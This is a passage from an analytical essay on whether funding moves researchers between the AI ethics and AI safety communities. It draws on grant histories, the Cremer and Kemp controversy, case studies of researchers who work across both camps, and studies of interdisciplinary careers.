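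- 24% had gone further, and either reframed studies to make them less sensitive (7%) or dropped them (17%).
- Four people had changed jobs, and one of them had left academic research.
- About 10% said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the work.

Relabelling was about twice as common as changing or dropping a study. Kempner relied on self-reports, and people who had left research may have been less likely to reply. She also studied a threat, and people may respond differently to an offer of money. Still, a quarter of these researchers changed what they studied after an attack, even though none of them lost a grant because of it.

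### Three changes in AI funding

Nobody seems to have done a similar survey of AI researchers. Three recent funding changes could partly substitute for one, because their causes had little to do with any individual researcher's beliefs.

| Change | If incentives select | If incentives convert | If researchers relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund opens and collapses, 2022 | Grantees already worked on safety, and some leave research when the money stops | Grantees take up safety after the grant, and some later go back | Old projects acquire a paragraph about catastrophe |
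| Government cancels grants, 2025 | Ethics researchers leave or find other donors, but keep their topics | Researchers who lost grants change topic, perhaps to safety | The same studies continue without words such as "bias" |
| Safety funding grows, 2025–26 | More people who already wanted to work on safety get paid | Established researchers from other areas take up safety questions | Safety vocabulary spreads faster than safety methods |

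The Future Fund opened in late February 2022. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). Its open call drew more than 1,700 applications, of which it funded 69, or 4%. Applications that focused squarely on its priorities did much better, as we would expect if the fund was selecting people who already shared them. The staff had hoped that founders from neighbouring networks would start new projects, and were disappointed. This fits Myers's finding that people rarely move far for money, although the call was open for only three weeks.

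The fund's smaller grants look more like attempts to convert people. It made more than 30 grants of between $1,450 and $175,000 for career transitions and developing talent. One supported a recent law graduate to work full-time on biosecurity policy when he might otherwise have joined a law firm. He had already written a paper on the treaty against biological weapons, so the grant probably changed his career more than his interests.

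The fund also encouraged relabelling, or at least made it profitable. It paid for the 2022 prizes at a computer vision conference, where the organisers wanted robustness papers that were more relevant than usual to long-term threats.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 doesn't clearly show which grantees would have returned to their old topics without its money. Bastian Stern announced in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* that Open Philanthropy was inviting applications from grantees who had lost funding, so some may have carried on with a new donor. ChatGPT was also released that month, which gave researchers another reason to work on AI.

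Nobody seems to have published a study of where the grantees went, or of what they had worked on before applying.

In 2025 the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants, with about $3 billion unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. Some of the NSF grants supported work in AI ethics. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who studied how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others who were helping people detect deepfakes.

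The NSF's grant cuts mainly targeted efforts to bring underrepresented groups into science, not AI ethics. By one count, the agency had terminated roughly 1,500 grants, and more than half of them funded such efforts, according to *NSF’s grant cuts fall heaviest on scientists from underrepresented groups*.

Researchers found it hard to predict which projects were at risk. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, had three NSF grants and lost the one for AI literacy, without official explanation. She told Miller and Zimmer (2025) of the New York Times that she had considered that grant "totally safe".

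Slightly more than half of the terminated grants had appeared on a list that Senator Ted Cruz compiled, according to Education Week (2025). Some grants seem to have been listed because of a single word, such as "diversity" in research on plant biodiversity.

A study could make use of this arbitrariness. If some researchers lost grants because of a chance choice of words rather than their convictions, the study could compare their later topics with those of similar researchers who kept their funding. The arbitrariness also gave everyone else a strong reason to relabel their work, and Kempner's results suggest that many did.

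After a court issued an injunction on 23 June 2025, the NSF reinstated some awards, so award holders who lost funding briefly can also be compared with those who lost it for good.

The pressure also depended on a person's position. Fiesler still had a professorship and two grants. Eos reported that Maddy Jalbert, who was testing ways to counter online misinformation, lost a two-year postdoctoral fellowship after eight months. If the cancellations converted anyone, they probably converted people at Jalbert's stage more often than professors.

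A first step in testing whether money redrew the line between the communities would be to count the AI ethics grants among the cancellations and record what their holders did next. A researcher who lost a grant for work on bias could move to safety topics, but could also apply to Humanity AI, keep working without a grant or leave for a company. Only moves to safety topics would support the idea that money redrew the line.

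Safety donors planned to spend far more in 2026 than in 2025, and more people wanted to join the field. The rise in applications to MATS, a training program for safety researchers, fits three explanations equally well: the money attracted people who already cared about safety, it changed researchers' views, or it led them to relabel their existing work as safety. But donors with so many applicants don't need to change anyone's views. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them, received more than 100 applications in its first round and funded eight, according to Manifund.

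This change is the hardest of the three to learn from because it affected the whole field at once and left no obvious comparison group. AI systems also became much more capable during the same two years, so a researcher who moved into safety in 2026 might have moved for the money, or might have changed her mind after seeing what the new systems could do.

The content of papers is also not enough to tell whether researchers followed incentives or conviction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers had become more like ethics papers. This could have happened because ethics researchers relabelled their work as safety, or because safety researchers became interested in bias.

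### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

The best available test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed it. Suppose a funder scores proposals out of 100 and supports those with 80 or more. Applicants who score 81 and 79 probably differ mostly by luck, such as which reviewer they got. If their careers then diverge, the grant is the likely cause.

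The Future Fund nearly had the data to test whether funding moved researchers. Its first reviewers gave about 20% of applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund supported 18% of these, leaving about 280 well-rated applications unfunded. A reader of its report suggested assessing the rejected applications a few years later, but FTX was bankrupt within five months. The data would have been limited anyway, because the first reviewer's score didn't decide the outcome and the open call produced only 15 AI grants.

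Current programmes could provide better evidence of whether funding moves researchers. MATS scores its applicants. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where part-time evaluators judge proposals for several safety donors, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Humanity AI's open call could show whether ethics funding has the same effect as safety funding.

The study would need to do three things:

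1. Before any decisions, record what each applicant has worked on and how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.
2. Follow everyone for at least six years, including people who leave research, because Myers found that the effects of grants faded after four to five.
3. Have judges who don't know who won classify each person's questions, data and methods separately from the wording of her titles and abstracts.

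The table below uses invented numbers for 100 boundary researchers just above a safety donor's cut-off and 100 just below it.

| Group | Mainly safety | Mainly ethics | Left research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Rejected, if the grant only selects | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| Rejected, if the grant converts | 55 | 35 | 10 |

The grant adds 15 people to safety in both cases. If it only selects who stays in research, those 15 would otherwise have left. If it converts researchers, they would otherwise have worked on ethics. The other 55 would have worked on safety anyway, so a donor who credited the grant with all 70 would greatly overstate its effect.

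Reliably detecting a difference of 15 percentage points would take about 160 people on each side of the cut-off. Few programmes have that many applicants that close to it, so several funders would have to share their records, with applicants' consent. Rejected applicants may also find money elsewhere. If 40 out of 100 did, the decision would have determined whether someone had a grant for only the other 60, and the effect among them would be 15 in 60, or one in four.

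Comparing grant winners with losers would miss most relabelling, because both groups have already written their applications to suit the funder. Measuring relabelling would require comparing each application with the applicant's earlier papers. Comparing winners with losers would also miss a student who switches from studying bias to studying deception to improve her chances, since she has changed topic whether or not she wins. Finding people like her would require tracking the topics of likely applicants, including those who never apply, before and after a funder announces a call.

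## Researchers who refused a single label and what it cost them

We have no study that follows grant applicants, so most of what we know about how working between the two communities hurts a researcher comes from people who did it. Such a researcher may lose a grant, or avoid some work for fear of losing one. Colleagues in each field may doubt that she belongs there, and readers may be hostile to her work. She also has to learn two literatures, which takes time that a specialist can spend on another paper.

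Fear of losing a grant can keep a researcher from publishing a paper even if no funder would have punished them for it.

### What Cremer and Kemp argued

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have left the most detailed account. In 2021 both were studying existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their field has AI as one of its main subjects and shares donors with AI safety. Cremer and Kemp thought the field's work was vital, but they asked whose values it builds in and who gets to decide, as AI ethics researchers do about algorithms.

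Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs:

- **transhumanism**, which sees value in exploring forms of life beyond present human biology
- **total utilitarianism**, which aims for the greatest total well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better
- **strong longtermism**, under which expected effects on the far future can decide what we should do now

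Cremer and Kemp traced the approach to Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers anything that permanently stops humanity from reaching "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Under that definition, existential catastrophes include both a nuclear war that soon kills everyone and a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. They thought few people would put the two in the same category.

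They gave some evidence that the approach is unusual. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. They acknowledged that an unpopular belief can still be true, but objected that a field whose advice affects everyone shouldn't rely on one unusual view when nobody is sure which moral theory is right.

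Cremer and Kemp also worried that the research could increase the danger. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept, and extinction would be the greatest emergency. Bostrom had written that worldwide surveillance might be necessary if someone invented a technology that made it easy to destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp feared that an aspiring autocrat could use such an argument. They also asked why the field so rarely considered stopping dangerous technologies, more than a year before the pause letter made that demand famous.

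Their main remedy was to study how extinction could happen separately from the question of which future would be best. A more varied group of researchers could then work on the first question, and surveys and citizens' assemblies could help to answer the second.

### The warnings about funding

Both authors worked at institutes with ties to the donors whose ideas they were criticising. By their own count, Open Philanthropy had given the Oxford institute more than $14 million, and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had co-founded the Cambridge centre. Kemp told Jones and Klemperer (*Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*, 2022) that he had drifted away from effective altruism but was more or less forced back at the end of 2018 because its donors were the main funders of research on catastrophic risk. If he was right, a researcher in his position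 had few other places to apply for funding.

*Democratising Risk* came out as a preprint in December 2021, and Cremer described its history in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021). The preprint was the 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, and the authors had chosen about half of them because they were likely to be sceptical. Many gave careful criticism that improved the paper, but others tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Senior scholars said in private that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

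Cremer later wrote in Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that some people feared the authors' institutes might vanish. She did not say any funder had made a threat, and in 2021 she wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether the concerns were justified. The warnings came from people in the field, some of whom may have depended on the same donors. Researchers can therefore pressure one another to respect what they think a donor wants, even if they are wrong.

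They had some reason to think agreement mattered. In 2019 someone leaked to Cremer a draft system for scoring attendees at effective altruism conferences. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's coordinating body, were testing it. The criteria included integrity, IQ and "being value-aligned". People who worked on global poverty or climate change got low scores, while those who worked on AI or for the movement's organisations got the highest. The person behind the system told Cremer the centre had dropped it.

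### What other effective altruists replied

Several funders replied in the comments on Cremer's post. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, was sorry to hear about her experience and offered to help find money for in-depth criticism of the movement and of longtermism. Another funder promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutes in any decision he made. A third commenter wrote that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which distributes donations within the movement, also wanted to fund critiques.

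These were public promises from funders, so they are fairly good evidence that nobody planned to retaliate. But they came too late to help anyone who had already abandoned a similar paper. They also did not solve a harder problem, which is that a funder with no wish to punish a critic can still reject her because he sincerely thinks her work is bad.

The commenters argued about this at length. One, who went by Rubi, thought the paper tried to cover too much and ignored obvious replies, such as the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. Rubi thought it would be wrong for critics to lose funding for challenging the dominant view, but reasonable if they consistently argued badly. Others answered that people find it hard to separate the quality of an argument from their dislike of its conclusion.

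Another commenter thought that having more funders would help, provided they didn't defer to one another. Suppose a good but unwelcome proposal has a 50% chance of rejection at each of five funders. If they judge independently, all five will reject it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the other four copy the first one's decision, the researcher still has a 50% chance of getting nothing. So the number of safety funders is a poor guide to how much dissent the field can support.

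Cremer and Kemp replied that their critics demanded more of them than of the field's best-known texts. One reviewer had asked them to focus on one section and also to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives. Anyone writing for readers with different training can expect such requests, and meeting them all would take several papers.

The paper also changed some readers' minds. One commenter, who recommended grants, became less convinced that technological development is inevitable and wanted more research on how people could influence it.

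Cremer's post did not mention that Émile P. Torres, who later developed the TESCREAL argument with Timnit Gebru, had worked with Kemp on an early draft. When this came out, a commenter called the omission deceptive and asked whether it explained the hostile reception.

Cremer, commenting as CarlaZoeC, answered that the people in her story knew nothing about the early draft. She had joined the project in December 2020 and thought its tone and content needed major changes. The three stopped working together because they wanted to write different papers and Torres had already published large parts of the draft elsewhere. She added that one reason not to write with Torres was Torres's reputation among effective altruists, which might lead readers to dismiss the arguments.

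If Cremer's account is right, dislike of Torres can't explain the warnings. Her answer is also unusually direct evidence for the political explanation, because she says that a colleague's standing with one camp affected her choice of co-author, although other disagreements mattered too.

### What the paper cost its authors

Cremer reported that she and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. They spent months defending its claims. Neither reported losing a grant or a job because of it.

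Nearly a year later, Cremer was working on a doctorate at Oxford with funding from the Future of Humanity Institute, according to *The good delusion* (Kinstler, 2022). Kinstler gives no date for the award, so it may predate the paper's publication. Kemp was still at Cambridge. Cremer recalled that FTX's charitable fund had been interested in several projects she cared about. After the paper came out, she wrote that effective altruists had "so far been kind" to her.

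In February 2022 she spent an hour in MacAskill's office proposing reforms to the movement, including incentives for whistleblowers, reports on conflicts of interest and democratic control over some grants. By her account, none of them led to anything, although the movement ran a contest for essays criticising it. MacAskill told Kinstler that he favoured a wider range of donors, and disputed that he was satisfied with how the movement raised and distributed money.

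After FTX collapsed that November, Cremer gained a much larger audience because she had warned about the movement's dependence on a few powerful people. She also faced new attacks. She wrote that she was "rather sick" of effective altruists telling her she argued in bad faith, and that some accused her of exploiting the moment for publicity.

Accounts differ on whether Cremer ever called herself an effective altruist. Kinstler describes her as an early public face of effective altruism in Germany who had stopped using the label by about 2020, but Cremer wrote in Vox that she had always refused it. She later said her big mistake was to comment on the movement without belonging to it, because its members then expected detailed solutions to their problems from her.

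This case is probably better evidence of the consequences of criticising a field's donors than of ordinary work that combines ethics and safety. Cremer and Kemp told a small field that its founding ideas were dangerous and that its donors had too much power. A researcher who tests one model for both bias and deception isn't accusing anyone.

### Researchers who reported no such cost

Refusing to choose a side hasn't kept the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh from good jobs or influence. She has argued for cooperation between the two fields. In her paper with Gyevnár, she lists posts in two departments at Carnegie Mellon University and at Google DeepMind. She also helped a safety-minded donor decide which fairness projects to support.

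Her paper with Gyevnár shows how much time the work can take. To compare the fields' risks and remedies, one of them coded the titles and abstracts of all 3,555 papers twice, first with categories from each paper's own field and then with a combined list. A study of only one field could have coded about half as many papers, once each, which is roughly a quarter of the work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that silence has advantages. A researcher who never compares the two fields avoids divisive arguments and may protect her institution's funding from political conflict. They add that bringing the communities together may not be desirable, since separate groups can pursue ideas that a forced compromise would weaken. On that view, some specialists who stay on one side are making a reasonable choice and need not be acting out of fear.

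Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" for a machine learning workshop in 2020, four years before it became widely available as a preprint. They took AI safety's founding agenda seriously and argued that real failures also depend on the people and institutions around a system. They report no penalty for this in the paper. Raji was already well known for testing facial recognition systems for racial and gender bias, and in 2023 Time magazine listed her among the 100 most influential people in AI. Working on safety did her no visible harm, but her reputation came mainly from her ethics work, so it isn't evidence that the safety work helped her.

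In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published an editorial in Science called "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" They argued that technical methods alone can't make AI safe, and that no group of experts should decide by itself which risks count and whose values a system should follow. Cremer and Kemp had made a similar argument about existential risk, but Lazar and Nelson's editorial doesn't mention any warnings or lost collaborators.

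The authors' positions may explain part of the difference. Lazar was a professor at the Australian National University, and Nelson had overseen the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Cremer was an early-career researcher at an institute that safety donors supported. The editorial was also short and didn't attack particular thinkers at length. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that a researcher's dependence on a funder may matter as much as what she argues.

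Alan Chan was a doctoral student in Montreal when he led the 2023 FAccT paper on increasingly agentic systems, so his case is a better test of what happens to junior researchers. FAccT accepted another paper on AI agents from him and his colleagues the next year, and he became a research fellow at GovAI. He has reported no setbacks from refusing a single label. But his path also partly fits the funding explanation, because he kept publishing at the main ethics conference while working for an organisation much closer to safety donors than to civil-rights funders.

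David Krueger, one of Chan's co-authors, has criticised the safety community on its own forum, LessWrong. He wrote that some of the site's unsupported claims, such as that AI systems will be rational agents, lead established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but feel very sure. Transformer reports this criticism and says academics were long suspicious of alignment research. Someone who wants the respect of both groups can therefore lose standing with academics for posting on the forum, and with forum users for repeating what academics think of them. Krueger has nonetheless become a professor, and Transformer mentions no harm to his career.

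### What crossing fields costs in other sciences

These cases are too few, and the researchers too different from one another, to show how crossing fields usually affects a career. Larger studies of other sciences give a better idea.

In *Interdisciplinary Research Has Consistently Lower Funding Success* (2016), Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua examined 18,476 proposals, both successful and rejected, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Applicants had listed the research fields their projects involved. The team placed these fields on a branching tree, like a family tree of species, and measured how far apart each project's fields were. A project that combined two branches of biology would score low, and one that combined biology with history would score high.

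The further apart a project's fields were, the less likely it was to be funded. This held after the team controlled for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. The study doesn't show whether reviewers were unfair to broad proposals or whether such proposals were weaker on average, perhaps because it is hard to explain two fields in the space allowed for one.

Bromham's result applies to some researchers who work across both camps much more than others. Both camps include many computer scientists, so a study that measures bias and deception in the same model could stay entirely within computer science and score very low on Bromham's measure of interdisciplinarity. The score would rise if the researcher also interviewed rejected job applicants and analysed employment law. The Australian evidence therefore suggests that mixing disciplines lowers the chance of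 funding, but it is weak evidence about mixing ethics with safety when the methods are the same.

In *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017), Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko studied almost 900 scientists already working at American research centres, and their 32,000 articles. Those who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but received more citations. The authors suggest that learning another field and working with people trained differently takes longer, and that interdisciplinary papers may also have more trouble in review.

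Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who is judging. Suppose a specialist publishes ten papers in six years that get 20 citations each, while a boundary researcher publishes seven that get 35 each. The boundary researcher has more citations in total (245 against 200), but a committee that counts papers would promote the specialist. Citations also build up slowly, so a young boundary researcher has fewer papers when she comes up for her first promotion and may get most of her extra citations afterwards, if she stays in research.

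People who connect separate groups can also benefit from being rare. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), the sociologist Ronald Burt studied 673 managers at a large American electronics company. Managers whose contacts spanned otherwise unconnected groups were more likely to have ideas that senior colleagues thought valuable, and they tended to earn more and get better evaluations. Burt calls such people brokers, and they can take an idea that is ordinary in one group to another where it is new.

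Kasirzadeh's career fits this pattern, since a donor or a conference that wants both communities has few people to choose from. The small number of authors who connect the two co-authorship networks may benefit in the same way. But the benefit depends on both groups wanting to hear from each other. If one group considers the other dangerous, its members may see a broker as a traitor. That risk was probably smaller for Burt's managers, who all worked for the same company. The reward could also shrink if many more researchers learned to work on both sides.

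### The people missing from these cases

Almost everyone described here stayed in research long enough to become known. People who gave up, or who quietly chose one community after a bad experience, don't appear.

Any harm that drives researchers away will look less common among those who stay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 researchers try to work between the communities and 40 suffer serious harm as a result. Of those 40, 30 leave research or pick a side. Of the other 60, six do the same for unrelated reasons. Someone who interviews the 64 who remain will find that only 10, or 16%, suffered serious harm, compared with 40% of the original group. The study of research-centre scientists has the same weakness, because it included only people who already had jobs.

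Cremer received about a dozen private messages from effective altruists who thanked her for speaking up or admitted that they had been afraid to. One wrote, "I was too cowardly to post on the issue publicly." Another reported trying to point out problems and said that "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded." This is the only specific claim of lost funding in her account, and because it is anonymous, nobody can check whether the funder had another reason.

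Many of the disillusioned people Kinstler interviewed also didn't want to be identified, because they feared the community would reduce their funding or offer them less work. A spokesman for the Centre for Effective Altruism denied that it would retaliate and said it encouraged debate. In *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, an effective altruist who noticed a few "potshots" in Cremer's Vox essay still found the messages upsetting and wanted the movement to remove the fear as soon as possible.

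It is not certain that any of these people was an AI researcher who worked across both camps. Some may have objected to how the movement spent its money rather than to the division between ethics and safety. The evidence also comes almost entirely from the safety side, with no comparable account of an ethics researcher who lost friends or grants for taking extinction seriously. The dismissals at Google are not an example, because those researchers lost their jobs after disputes with the company, not for working with the safety community.

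Publicity creates a bias in the other direction. Journalists and forum readers are more interested in a researcher who says her field tried to silence her than in one who published a paper on both ethics and safety without trouble. Serious conflict is probably more common among researchers who speak publicly about their experience than among all those who work across the two camps. The missing cases could include people who suffered more than Cremer and many who had no trouble at all.

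Researchers could look for both groups without waiting for a new grant programme. They could take the mixed papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, remove those that matched a keyword by accident, and ask each remaining paper's first author why they continued, stopped or chose a side. Those who never wrote another paper would be the hardest to find, and their answers would probably be the most useful.
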